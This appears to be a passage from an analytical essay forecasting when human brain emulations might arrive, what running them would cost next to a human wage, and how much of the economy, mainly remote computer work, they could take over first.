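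Hardware came last in 56 percent of the successful futures, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. That ranking now looks doubtful, since the 2025 review by Zanichelli and colleagues puts experimental data ahead of hardware as the main barrier. The order affects how much warning people would get. If hardware comes last, emulated mice will probably be running years before any emulated human, which will give people plenty of warning. If neuroscience comes last, the field could seem stuck for decades and then succeed quite suddenly, with cheap computers already available.

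The start date also needs updating, because twelve years of Sandberg's thirty-year range for it have passed and nobody has started scanning a whole human brain finely enough to trace its wiring. Excluding the past dates moves the average start from 2029 to 2035. This delays emulation by several years in scenarios where scanning or neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, but has little effect in scenarios limited by hardware.

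Sandberg asked readers to take the results with "a great deal of salt", because most of the inputs were his own guesses. The simulation is most useful for showing which of those guesses most affect the results.

### Newer estimates

In his 2026 essay, Schons estimated dates for several species, based on dozens of conversations with experts and on trends in the technology. He thinks an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval fish could come in three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these timelines optimistic. He writes that the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could come ten years later and the human 20 to 50 years later, or almost 2100 at the latest.

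The 2030s date for a mouse emulation leaves little time. BRAIN CONNECTS, an American programme, aims to map a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Schons (2025) wrote in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that recording the activity of every neuron in a mouse may have to wait until late this century, if it happens at all. A mouse emulation in the 2030s would therefore have to predict how neurons behave from their structure instead. For a human emulation, he allows tens of billions of dollars in total, which is less than his $100 billion for the first connectome alone. He must be counting on much cheaper microscopes by the 2040s.

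Schons's dates are for a generic brain that can learn. He considers copying a particular person's memories and personality more speculative still, so an employer who wants a copy of a trained lawyer would have to wait beyond the late 2040s even if all those dates proved correct.

Neuroscientists as a group are much less hopeful. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 312 of them. The median respondent expected the first emulated worm around 2045, the first mouse around 2065 and the first human around 2125, with a 10 percent chance of a human by 2075 and a 90 percent chance by 2200. The standard was strict, since an emulation's behaviour had to be indistinguishable from the original individual's. Respondents chose from a list of years that skipped from 2095 to 2125, so the median date for a human is imprecise. Response rates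 were also low, at 7 percent in the larger group contacted and 12 percent in the smaller group of memory specialists.

The same respondents estimated the chance that researchers could, even in theory, use a detailed structural map of an animal's preserved brain to build an emulation with that animal's long-term memories. The median estimate was 40 percent if researchers had recordings of activity only from other members of its species, and 62 percent if they had also recorded from the animal itself before preserving its brain. Nobody expects to record a whole human brain neuron by neuron, so the lower figure is more relevant to humans, and it leaves a substantial chance that the whole approach would fail.

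On the forecasting site Metaculus, 173 people have answered *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019), and their combined estimate in October 2025 was November 2073. The range around it, given on the page of a related question, *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), runs from 2042 to 2207. Sandberg's result is close to that, but this is weak confirmation, since people who answer such a question may well have read his paper. Hanson wrote in 2016 that cheap emulations would arrive "within perhaps a century", which implies a first emulation before about 2116, but he gives no calculation.

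| Forecast | Method | First human emulation | Stated spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Computing trends | Before 2050, if level 5 is enough | None |
| Sandberg | Simulation from his own estimates | 2064, if it ever arrives | 2053 to 2080 (middle half) |
| Schons | Expert conversations and trends | Late 2040s, generic brain | 20 to 50 years later |
| Metaculus | 173 forecasters | 2073 | 2042 to 2207 |
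| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | Survey of 312 neuroscientists | 2125, one individual | 2075 to 2200 (10 to 90 percent) |

For a copy of a particular worker, the late 2040s looks like roughly the earliest date worth planning for. The second half of this century seems more likely, and the next century is entirely possible.

### Two projects with a deadline

Most of these dates are too far off to check, but Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, set deadlines that have passed. In 2005 he began the Blue Brain Project, whose eventual goal was a biologically accurate software replica of the human brain. He conceded at the time that this was more than a few years away (Fitzgerald, *Mind over matter*, 2006). By 2009 he was saying "we can do it in 10 years" (*When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours*, 2010). When the much larger Human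 Brain Project started in 2013 with Markram as director, he again promised a cell-level simulation of the human brain within a decade, which moved the deadline from 2019 to 2023.

Neither Blue Brain nor the Human Brain Project produced an emulation, or anything very near one. Blue Brain produced partial models of rat brains, one with 4.2 million neurons, which Schons puts at less than a tenth of the brain. The Human Brain Project closed in September 2023 without its whole-brain simulation. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that the project's researchers mapped about 200 brain regions in three dimensions. They also built a map of one part of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, with around 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. Others made personalised brain models that surgeons are testing in a trial with 356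 epilepsy patients. By its own count in *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, the project also produced more than 3,000 publications. An independent expert panel later found that the project had significantly advanced neuroscience, according to the *Independent expert report* from EBRAINS, the platform that grew out of it.

The project fell short partly because of money and management. The European Union and its partners had promised €1 billion, but the project received €607 million. In 2014 more than 150 scientists signed a letter attacking the way it was run, and its board replaced the three-person leadership the following year. But better funding and management would not have been enough to meet the deadline, because nobody had mapped more than a tiny part of any mammal's brain, and modellers had to guess at most of the wiring.

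It would be unfair to hold Markram's record against every other forecaster, because he was leading a project that needed funds. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist outside the project, doubts it would have got them without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". Schons is in a similar but milder position, since he argues for more investment in the field, but he gives error bars of up to 50 years and Markram gave none. The roadmap's record is mixed too. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation immediately. People have attempted it, but eighteen years later nobody has finished.

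### What more money could speed up

Sandberg and Bostrom expected money to help most where the same work has to be done on a larger scale. If scanning speed or computing power is the limit, a funder can buy more microscopes or chips. Money does much less to speed up research into how neurons work. They also noted that computers improve without emulation projects, because other customers pay for them. Almost nobody else needs machines that handle thousands of blocks of brain tissue, or software that infers a synapse's behaviour from its image, so an emulation funder would make the most difference there.

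The middle of Sandberg's range of computing budgets is about $30 million. A project with $1 billion could buy about thirty times as much computing power, so it could afford sufficient hardware five or six years earlier on the roadmap's fast trend and nearly ten years earlier on its slow one. A mouse has about a thousandth as many synapses as a human, so by the roadmap's figures a billion-dollar computer could run a human emulation in the same year that a million-dollar computer could first run a mouse emulation.

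Starting a large scanning and neuroscience programme now would remove the wait for a start date, which averages nine more years in Sandberg's simulation when updated to 2026. It would not guarantee quick results. Schons points out that chemistry and physics limit how fast much of the tissue work can go, that researchers need years of practice to do it well, and that dozens of steps depend on earlier ones. For the same reasons, he doubts AI will speed up the whole process as much as it speeds up tracing neurons.

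A human emulation at $40 billion would be a small expense for a government, but it would cost five times what Schons estimates the world spent on basic neuroscience in the past ten years. Companies could pay for it, but Sandberg and Bostrom expected them to hold back until somebody had demonstrated the key technologies, there was a plausible route to profit, and investors could be sure of owning what they had paid for. By then the hard scientific problems might be solved, and the money would go towards scaling up methods that already worked. The final stage, from a mouse to a human, could then go faster than any earlier one.

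A different risk is that money arrives before anyone knows what a scan has to record. Schons estimates that the studies that would show this cost tens of millions of dollars each, and hardly anyone is doing them. A funder who skipped them might fill a plant with electron microscopes, then learn that a model needs protein data the microscopes can't collect, and have to start again with another brain.

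## How long from the first emulation to one that is cheaper than a human worker?

The first human emulation could be a complete scientific success and still be a worker nobody would hire. Somebody has to pay for the chips and power that run it, and if an hour of its work costs $40,000 and is worth $40, an employer will hire a person. Step 2 of the forecast therefore starts only when the running cost, the price of one hour at human speed, falls below the value of what the emulation produces in that hour. (The scan costs money too, but all the copies can share that bill.)

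If the first emulation ran at today's computing prices, it would probably take 20 years or more for emulations to become cheaper than human workers. Computing will be cheaper by the time the first emulation runs, however, and if slow progress in neuroscience delays it long enough, it could be cheaper than a human worker from the start.

### How much arithmetic an emulation needs

Zanichelli and colleagues calculated what a human emulation would need using a fairly detailed model. It divides each neuron into five compartments and follows the ion channels in each. Its synapses grow weaker or stronger for a few seconds after use, but they don't change permanently, so the model has no long-term learning. The computer updates everything 10,000 times a second, which takes 3.45 million operations a second for each neuron and 80,000 for each synapse:

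- 86 billion neurons × 3.45 million = 3.0 × 10¹⁷
- 170 trillion synapses × 80,000 = 1.36 × 10¹⁹

The total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, but nobody knows whether this estimate assumes the right level of detail. AI Impacts (2015), a research group that studies the future of AI, found published estimates of the brain's computing needs ranging from 10¹² to 10²⁸.

Synapses account for 98 percent of the computation, so simpler neuron models barely reduce the total. The leaky integrate-and-fire rule, at about six operations per step, would cut the neurons' share to around 5 × 10¹⁵ and the total by only 2 percent. This is probably why Schons arrived at nearly the same total, 10¹⁹, for the simplest possible neurons.

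A larger saving comes from leaving idle synapses alone. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that cortical neurons fire only one to five times a second, so nearly all of the 10,000 updates calculate that nothing has happened. Between spikes, a synapse's variables drift back to their resting values along a known curve. If x is the distance from rest and τ the time the drift takes, then

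x(t + Δt) = x(t) · e^(−Δt/τ).

The program doesn't have to update the synapse until a spike arrives, when it can calculate the synapse's current state in about 100 operations. At one spike a second, each synapse requires about 100 operations a second instead of 80,000.

The neurons still need regular updates, so the total falls much less than 800-fold. Tripling the synapse figure to allow for overhead gives the post's estimate of 3.5 × 10¹⁷, a 40-fold reduction. Most of the remaining computation is now for the neurons, so simplifying them would cut the total by another factor of six.

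Zanichelli and colleagues also expect large savings from this method, but they warn that the savings shrink when many neurons fire at once and that most simulation software doesn't support the method yet.

### Why memory sets the number of chips

The post measures hardware in H100s, an Nvidia data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of fast memory. Brain simulation can't use the chip's fastest circuits, which suit the dense, regular arithmetic of AI, so an H100 performs about 67 trillion operations a second, or 130 trillion at lower precision. Adding long-term plasticity roughly doubles the work, and traffic between chips reduces the savings. The post concludes that about 5,000 chips could do the arithmetic, but it appears to count the benefit of lower precision twice. Correcting this gives about 9,000.

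The error doesn't change the post's conclusion, because memory limits the emulation before arithmetic does. A synapse's data must stay in fast memory even when the synapse is idle. The post estimates that the data, including plasticity, would take up 3.5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), which would fill about 44,000 H100s. Its central case uses 2 petabytes and its optimistic case 1 petabyte. After rounding, the range is 10,000 to 40,000 chips, with a central estimate of 20,000.

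The two lower figures depend on deleting a large share of the weakest synapses, and nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works afterwards. A copy of a trained lawyer made this way might lack some of the lawyer's legal knowledge. The post's own estimate of the information in a human brain is about 2 petabytes, twice what the optimistic case would store. If the variables for learning need higher precision, the total rises to 4.5 petabytes, or 56,000 chips. The top of the range is therefore easier to defend than the middle. According to the post, the AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain these calculations.

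A simulation supports the memory estimate. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The full model needed at least 4,608 nodes with 576 gigabytes each, or 2.65 petabytes in all. That is within the 1 to 3 petabytes that Zanichelli and colleagues give for a human-scale model, although the synapses in *CerebroSim* never change and so need no memory for learning.

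The team's program can also save memory by regenerating synapses whenever it needs them instead of storing them. This works because the model draws its individual synapses at random, within statistical limits taken from brain scans. In a smaller test, the method cut memory use to 21.8 percent of the original. An emulation would have to store all its synapses, because a particular person's synapses can't be generated from a random number.

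On 18,432 nodes, the simulation sustained 24.44 quadrillion operations a second, about 1 percent of their peak. The processors spend much of their time fetching scattered data, and the average message between them is only 357 bytes, too small to use the network well. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) describes the same problem in brain simulation generally, which involves little arithmetic, irregular memory access and disorderly communication.

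To run an emulation at human speed, 20,000 H100s would need to reach nearly half their peak rate. At 1 percent of peak, it would take more than 800,000 chips. That comparison is too harsh, because the simple neurons in *CerebroSim* leave the chips little to do except deliver spikes, and detailed neurons would give them more regular work. Still, according to the LessWrong post, the earlier Chinese simulation of 86 billion neurons ran at about 1/120 of natural speed on 14,000 GPUs. In December 2025, *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* reported that no GPU simulator for simple neurons could use a whole cluster and still meet neuroscientists' standards. The estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 chips thus assumes much better software than anyone has written. This may not be a serious obstacle, since there is little reason to write that software before there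 is a brain to run.

### From chips to an hourly cost

An emulation that runs on 20,000 chips, at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, costs $40,000 an hour. That is 1,000 times the pay of a $40-an-hour worker. Ten halvings would divide the cost by 1,024, bringing it to about the worker's pay. This would take about 20 years if costs halve every two years and about 30 if they halve every three.

Current H100 prices are mostly higher than $2 an hour. The price on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Renting without a long contract costs about $2 to $12, with a median near $3.39 in one survey quoted in Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026). Amazon charges $5.97 for capacity reserved and paid for in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). Buying is cheaper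 over time. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) lists the chip at $25,000 to $35,000. At the lower price, a chip that runs constantly for five years costs $0.57 an hour, before servers, networking, buildings and electricity.

The rate of future decline is less certain. Under the slower trend in the 2008 roadmap, the cost of computing halves about every two years. But an emulation needs memory and fast connections more than arithmetic, and these have improved more slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has roughly tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, memory bandwidth doubles in three years and link bandwidth in four. Memory capacity has grown faster, increasing 540-fold between a leading supercomputer of 2004 and one of 2024, or doubling every 2.2 years. None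 of these figures adjusts for price, so a cost-halving time of two to four years is a rough guess. The recent rise in contract prices reversed nearly half of one halving in five months, though newer chips may still provide more computing per dollar than an H100.

The table shows when an emulation would match a $40 wage if costs started falling from today's level.

| Chips and price | Cost per hour | Multiple of a $40 wage | Break-even, halving every 2 years | Every 3 years | Every 4 years |
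|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 bought, chip price only | $5,700 | 140 | 2040 | 2047 | 2055 |
| 20,000 on a one-year contract | $47,000 | 1,200 | 2046 | 2057 | 2067 |
| 40,000 on a one-year contract | $94,000 | 2,350 | 2048 | 2060 | 2071 |
| 40,000 at Amazon's price | $239,000 | 6,000 | 2051 | 2064 | 2076 |

Because the cost of emulation falls exponentially, even a large error in estimating it moves the break-even date by only a decade or so. The most expensive case costs about 40 times as much as the cheapest, but breaks even only 11 to 21 years later. Differences in wages also have a limited effect. An emulated specialist whose work is worth $400 an hour would break even 7 to 13 years before one whose work is worth $40, so emulations would probably replace very well paid workers first.

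Better software could shorten the wait much more than cheaper chips could. The LessWrong post cites an estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second may be enough for the brain's cognitive work, about a thousandth of the post's own figure for an emulation. Engineers might get closer to that estimate by training a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation. The author thinks this could work for a few seconds of behaviour but doubts that the imitation would stay faithful over months, as the person's memories and opinions changed. It may not need to if the job consists of short, separate tasks, such as a lawyer's review of one contract at a time.

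### When the computers are already waiting

The table's dates don't depend on when anyone emulates a brain, because chips get cheaper anyway. The gap between the first emulation and the first one worth hiring is therefore

gap = break-even year − year of the first emulation,

or zero if the result is negative.

With 40,000 chips on a contract, if the first emulation runs in 2048, roughly Schons's optimistic date, the gap is 0, 12 or 23 years, depending on how fast costs fall. If it runs in 2064, the median in Sandberg's simulation, the gap is zero at the two faster rates and seven years at the slowest. If it runs in 2073, the Metaculus forecast, the gap is zero in every case in the table except the last, where it is three years.

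Researchers call this situation a hardware overhang, meaning that enough cheap computing exists before the software that needs it. Hanson assumed one in 1994. In his scenario, computers reach the power of a human brain before anyone has a good model of brain cells, which helps to explain the sharp transition he predicted. In one example, he assumed that a brain needs 10¹⁵ instructions a second and 10¹⁵ bits of memory. Today that would take about 15 H100s for the instructions but some 1,600 for the memory.

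Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examine a similar argument about AI, versions of which came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff and the writer Vernor Vinge. Its premises are that processing power beyond the human brain's will become cheap within several decades, and that somebody will develop the software for human-level AI within two decades after that. Its conclusion is that such AI will probably exist before 2060. The second premise is weak for emulation, because cheap computers let programmers try out more ideas but can't record from a living brain. An overhang requires only the first premise and a delay in the neuroscience, and a longer delay makes it larger.

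The gap is long if computing is the last part to arrive. The first emulation would then run as soon as a project could afford a large enough machine, so its starting cost would depend on the project's budget, however much computing a brain needs. A $1 billion machine that lasts five years costs about $23,000 an hour, or 570 times the $40 hourly wage. That cost would have to halve just over nine times to match the wage, which would take 18 to 37 years. If the first project could spend only $10 million on its machine, the emulation would start at about $230 an hour and the gap would be 5 to 10 years. A larger budget therefore brings the first emulation sooner but lengthens the gap between it and one that is cheaper than a human worker.

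### Which part looks likely to come last

On present evidence, computing power probably won't be the last requirement for emulation to be met. At $30,000 each, 20,000 to 40,000 H100s cost $0.6–1.2 billion, and AI companies already operate larger clusters. If the detailed model includes enough detail, a rich company could buy the hardware for one human emulation now, but it would still lack a scan of a human brain and the rules for running the emulation.

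The choices that Feng and colleagues made also suggest that a lack of data is a bigger obstacle than hardware, which matches the ranking by Zanichelli and colleagues. Feng and colleagues had 11 million processor cores but left out plasticity, because biologists don't know enough about it to set its parameters across a whole brain. They also name the shortage of large, detailed recordings as a key challenge. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, likewise reports that detailed recordings from living brains remain difficult to collect.

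More microscopes can speed up scanning, but nobody has a comparable plan for finding the rules of plasticity. The functional model, especially its rules for learning, therefore looks most likely to come last.

In Sandberg's simulation, by contrast, hardware arrived last in 56 percent of successful runs. Much of the difference comes from the level of detail. His model centred on level 5 of the 2008 roadmap, which covers the electrical behaviour of neurons and needs 10²² operations a second, about 700 times the figure from Zanichelli and colleagues. Closing that gap takes between nine and ten more halvings, or 19 to 38 years. If an emulation also has to track small molecules, as at level 6, it needs a thousand times more computing power again, which adds another 20 to 40 years.

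So even if neuroscience is the last part to be solved, it could reveal that emulation needs more computing power than expected. A discovery in 2060 that learning depends on chemistry inside each synapse, for example, might complete the model but also make it far too expensive to run. Without such a discovery, a gap of less than ten years looks more likely than the 20 to 30 years in the worked example, because the first emulation is unlikely to arrive before the 2050s.

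### Faster copies, and how many

An emulation that thinks ten times as fast needs ten times as many operations a second. If arithmetic is the limit, it needs ten times as many chips and does ten hours' work in an hour, so the extra speed helps an employer meet a deadline but doesn't change the cost of the work.

When memory determines how many chips an emulation needs, those chips can run it faster than human speed because they have spare computing capacity. The LessWrong post estimates that 20,000 chips could run an emulation at up to five times human speed. At five times human speed, each hour of work would cost a fifth as much, and break-even would come five to nine years earlier. With the double counting corrected, the maximum is closer to twice human speed.

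Communication delays limit how much faster an emulation could run. The model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips must finish each step before the next can begin. At 100 times human speed, they would have one microsecond per step, which is less than the 1.07 microseconds a message takes to cross a single link on LineShine. The fastest simulation in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* ran at 20 times natural speed, on specialised hardware and for a small circuit of cortex. Hanson's tiny worker, who thinks 260 times faster than a person, would need a very different kind of computer.

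The supply of chips also limits the number of copies. The post uses a projection that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. Together they could run only 1,000 to 4,000 emulations, and 1 percent of them could run 10 to 40. If the cost of computing fell a thousandfold and the world's investment in chips stayed the same, the limit would be one to four million. The world has more than three billion workers, so an emulation could be cheaper than a person for years before there were enough copies to replace many people.

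Hanson expected the number of emulations to grow as fast as factories could build new brains and bodies, provided somebody paid for them. Emulations would also compete with AI companies for chips, and their demand would push prices up. Competition for chips already caused a jump in H100 contract prices between October 2025 and March 2026.

A long overhang would remove much of this limit. If the first emulation came 20 years after the break-even date, and costs had kept halving every two years, the same investment could buy enough chips to run one to four billion copies. Most of those chips would already be in use for other work, but their owners could switch them to emulations without waiting for new chips to be made.

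## Why would computer work come first, and how much of the economy is it?

The main reason to expect emulations to do computer work first is that they wouldn't need robotic bodies for it. A programmer's employer already receives her work over a network, so an emulation of her could send the same files from a data centre. An emulation of a cleaner, even if it cost less than a human worker, would need robotic arms, and somebody would have to build them, ship them to the right building and maintain them. This difference explains Hanson's remark that janitors would be safe for longer than programmers.

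### From a brain model to a finished document

When an emulated lawyer types a letter, the brain model produces the signals that would once have gone down her spinal cord. Software converts them into finger movements in a simulated hand and passes each keystroke to an ordinary word processor. If the simulated hand is clumsy, she makes typing errors and corrects them. For an emulated cleaner, software has to convert the same kind of signals into forces from real motors, fast enough to keep a robot upright on a wet floor, and send back the feel of the mop. Errors can break the robot or injure somebody.

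Digital work can also be done far from the customer. In the Future Thinkers podcast interview *Robin Hanson*, Hanson pointed out that light can reach anywhere on Earth within a human reaction time of about a tenth of a second. An emulation running at human speed could therefore talk to a client on another continent without either noticing a delay. Faster emulations would notice delays over shorter distances, and Hanson puts the limit for a natural meeting at 15 kilometres for those running at 1,000 times human speed. One data centre could supply legal work to every country that allowed it, while a robotic cleaner can clean only the building it is in.

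Copying is probably the biggest advantage. In another interview, Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson gives the example of training one emulation as a good lawyer and then making a billion copies. If the training costs $500,000, making a thousand copies brings the training cost down to $500 per copy. A company could copy a trained plumber just as easily, but a thousand plumbers need a thousand bodies, and copying the mind doesn't make those cheaper.

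Hanson describes a further saving that particularly suits desk work. An emulation that works for 8 hours and rests for 16 occupies its chips all day, so each hour of work costs three times as much as an hour of running the emulation. If computing costs halve every two to four years, this tripling delays the break-even date by three to six years. Hanson therefore expects most workers to be copies that start fresh, work for eight hours and then end, or retire to a much slower speed. The next copy would not remember that day's work. This hardly matters if the job is to review one contract, but it would ruin a negotiation that lasts for weeks.

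### Why a desk worker still needs a body

Hanson warns that an upload cut off from the world would go mad, which applies to an emulated lawyer as much as to an emulated cleaner. Sandberg includes "an adequate virtual or real embodiment" in his definition of emulation, and the roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom also requires some way for the brain model to experience having a body that interacts with its surroundings.

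The Conversation's *Silicon soul* describes how the psychologist Donald Hebb paid students to lie still day and night in glasses, gloves and helmets that blocked most of their senses. Many began to hallucinate, and few lasted more than a few days. An emulation with no input at all would probably do worse, because the students could at least feel themselves breathing.

Nobody has a full list of what the simulated body must supply. According to a Gizmodo article for which Sandberg was the expert adviser, it is hard to know which features of a real body matter. Besides sight and sound, the brain receives signals about breathing, heartbeat, hunger and posture, and hormones reach it through the blood. Hanson gave the hormonal regulation of emotion as an example of a detail that could drive a slightly faulty model mad.

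Vision is another difficulty, because the retina processes an image before the brain receives it, and a scan of the brain alone wouldn't include the retina. Programmers would have to write a generic retina, and the emulated brain would have to adapt to its output. Cochlear implants are an encouraging precedent. They are a very crude replacement for the ear, stimulating the hearing nerve through about twenty electrodes, yet many users learn to understand speech. But this often takes months of practice, and a model without plasticity couldn't learn from practice.

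Once programmers have solved these problems, the solution is cheap to run. Hanson told Gizmodo that even spectacular virtual worlds would cost little compared with the brain itself, and a plain office would cost less still. A robotic body requires most of the same work on nerves and senses, plus the machine itself. A laboratory that can run an emulated cleaner in a robot can therefore almost certainly run an emulated lawyer at a virtual desk, but one that can run the lawyer can't necessarily run the cleaner. This is a good argument that digital work won't come after physical work, though it doesn't show how much later physical work will come.

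The strongest reason to doubt that computer work would come first is that ordinary software may already do most office work by the time emulations arrive. Employers may then want emulations mainly for jobs that need a body. Hanson himself observed in 1994 that the human brain, compared with software, seems especially good at dealing with the physical world.

### How much work could go through a computer?

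The best-known measurement comes from a paper written during the pandemic, Dingel and Neiman's *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020). They used O*NET, a US government database that describes almost 1,000 occupations through surveys of workers. They classified an occupation as impossible to do from home if any one of 15 conditions applied, such as spending most of the day walking, working outdoors every day, or treating the handling of objects as very important. They then counted the people in each occupation and added up their wages.

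By this test, people could do 37 percent of US jobs entirely from home. These jobs pay better than average and account for 46 percent of wages. They include nearly all computing and legal jobs and 65 percent of office support jobs, but only 5 percent of jobs for doctors, nurses and other health practitioners, and none in construction, cooking or the cleaning of buildings.

Dingel and Neiman call the 37 percent an upper bound because they ignored obstacles that would make working from home difficult but not impossible. They classified 98 percent of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, which was reasonable while schools were closed. If teachers have to be in the classroom, the total falls to about 31 percent. But their test also excludes any occupation in which working directly with the public is very important, and an emulation could do some of that work by phone or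 video.

The share is above 40 percent in Sweden and the United Kingdom but below 25 percent in Mexico and Turkey. In countries with less than a third of US income per person, it may be only half the US figure. The first stage would therefore affect a smaller part of the economy in poor countries, though their call centres and software firms would face the same competition as those elsewhere.

Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies AI trends, counts tasks instead of whole jobs. The author had the AI model GPT-4o label every task in O*NET as remote or not, and checked a small random sample by hand. About 34 percent of tasks were remote. This is close to the 37 percent figure for whole jobs, but the agreement is partly a coincidence, because the remote tasks are spread across many occupations. All five of the most important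 tasks were remote in only 13 percent of occupations. The author suggests that people accepted a lower standard of remote service during the pandemic than they normally would.

Emulations without bodies could therefore do roughly a third of what American workers do, but could take over a much smaller share of whole jobs.

In Hanson's 2012 talk, by contrast, perhaps 80 percent of emulations do office work and 20 percent do physical work. That is 4 digital workers for each physical worker, almost seven times the US figure of 0.59. If the number of digital jobs stayed the same, about 85 percent of physical jobs would have to disappear to reach his ratio.

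Whom the workers serve helps explain the difference. Hanson was describing an economy made up mostly of emulations, which don't need cooks, nurses or bus drivers and can meet others in the same city without travelling. Wages also matter. In a passage from *The Age of Em* reprinted by Econlib, an economics website, Hanson argues that firms today hire fewer lawyers than janitors partly because lawyers cost more. Once anyone can copy a lawyer as easily as a janitor, he says, that reason disappears and firms hire more lawyers.

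None of this applies while most customers are still humans who need food. The 63 percent of jobs that fail Dingel and Neiman's test is therefore a better guide than the 20 percent to how much work would be left after the first stage.

### Unlimited lawyers, the same number of builders

Suppose digital labour becomes almost free while the number of people doing physical work stays the same. How much more can the economy produce? Economists often study such questions with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

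Y = A · [α · R^ρ + (1 − α) · N^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Y is output, R is digital labour, N is physical labour, A is the general level of technology, and α is the weight of digital labour. The elasticity σ measures how easily one kind of labour can replace the other. When σ is zero, the two must be used in fixed proportions, and when it is very high, they are nearly interchangeable.

Set Y, R, N and A to 1 for today's economy and α to 0.37. With an elasticity of one half, ρ is −1, and the formula becomes

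Y = 1 / (0.37/R + 0.63/N).

As R grows, 0.37/R shrinks towards zero and, with N still at 1, output approaches 1/0.63, or 1.59. Even infinite digital labour can raise output by only 59 percent, because every additional project eventually needs somebody to build, carry or repair something. Strictly, α should be the share of pay, not jobs, and using the 46 percent of wages raises the ceiling to 85 percent.

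If the elasticity is above one, ρ is positive and 0.37 · R^ρ grows without limit as R rises, so output has no ceiling. The table gives output as a multiple of today's, with physical labour fixed and α at 0.37.

| Elasticity | Digital labour × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.59 |
| 0.75 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 5.5 | 13 | none |
| 2 | 3.2 | 19 | 152 | none |

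The choice of elasticity matters far more than whether the digital share is 34 or 46 percent, but elasticity is much harder to measure.

An Epoch AI analysis uses the same function with a remote share of 34 percent, and assumes that digital labour grows 100- to 1,000-fold and that half of the displaced remote workers move to physical tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5, the US economy roughly doubles. With an elasticity of 10, which the analysis treats as more realistic, it grows more than tenfold. Over a decade, that would mean annual growth of over 7 percent in the first case and over 25 percent in the second.

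The lower result depends heavily on people changing jobs. If nobody did, the ceiling would be 52 percent. If half of the displaced workers change jobs, physical labour grows by about a quarter and the ceiling rises to 91 percent. At the upper end, the formula gives growth of about 31-fold if digital labour increases a hundredfold, and 300-fold if it increases a thousandfold. The author doesn't rely on numbers that large, and calls a tenfold expansion probable.

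The case for a high elasticity of substitution between digital and physical labour comes partly from the pandemic. About a third of American workers began working remotely, yet output fell by only about 9 percent, and much of that may have been due to people who stopped working altogether. But an accountant working from home is doing the same digital job as before, not replacing a builder. Warehouses, farms and hospitals also kept their physical workers, so the pandemic didn't show what happens when digital labour is abundant and physical labour limits output. The author acknowledges that the economy may instead have coped because much of its work was already digital, and argues that automating that work would then have a large effect anyway. That may be right, but the elasticity would still be unknown.

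A better clue is how easily firms substitute skilled for unskilled labour. The essay cites a review of 682 estimates of this elasticity of substitution. Most are between 1 and 3, but correcting for publication bias gives a value near 4. These estimates come from fairly modest changes in the workforce. In their CEPR column *How many jobs can be done at home?*, Dingel and Neiman themselves warned of important complementarities between jobs that can be done at home and jobs that can't.

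The elasticity might well start high and then fall, as firms make the easy substitutions first. A builder can use more design work to waste fewer bricks, but a house still needs bricks and somebody to lay them. Suppose the elasticity is 2 until digital labour has grown tenfold, and 0.5 after that. Output would first rise to 3.2 times today's level, as in the table, but could never exceed about 9 times today's level without more physical labour or better machines.

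The supply of chips would set a much lower limit at first. After a thousandfold fall in computing costs, today's level of investment could buy enough chips to run perhaps one to four million emulations. About 55 million Americans do jobs that pass Dingel and Neiman's test. Four million more workers would increase that labour by 7 percent and, at an elasticity of one half, raise US output by less than 3 percent. If each emulation did the work of four people by working day and night, output would rise by about 9 percent. Epoch AI's scenarios require tens of billions of digital workers. Without a long hardware overhang, the first stage could therefore begin on schedule and hardly show up in national statistics for years.

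### Jobs that don't divide neatly

A doctor examines patients and also writes notes, reads test results and argues with insurers. An emulation could take over the paperwork and leave the examinations to the doctor. A hospital might then employ fewer doctors, or the same number might see more patients. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay about AI from an American think tank, argues that the tasks left to people may limit how good a service is, and that they can become more valuable as the other tasks get cheaper. Lower prices can also attract new customers. Many jobs that mix computer and physical work would probably change a good deal before they disappeared.

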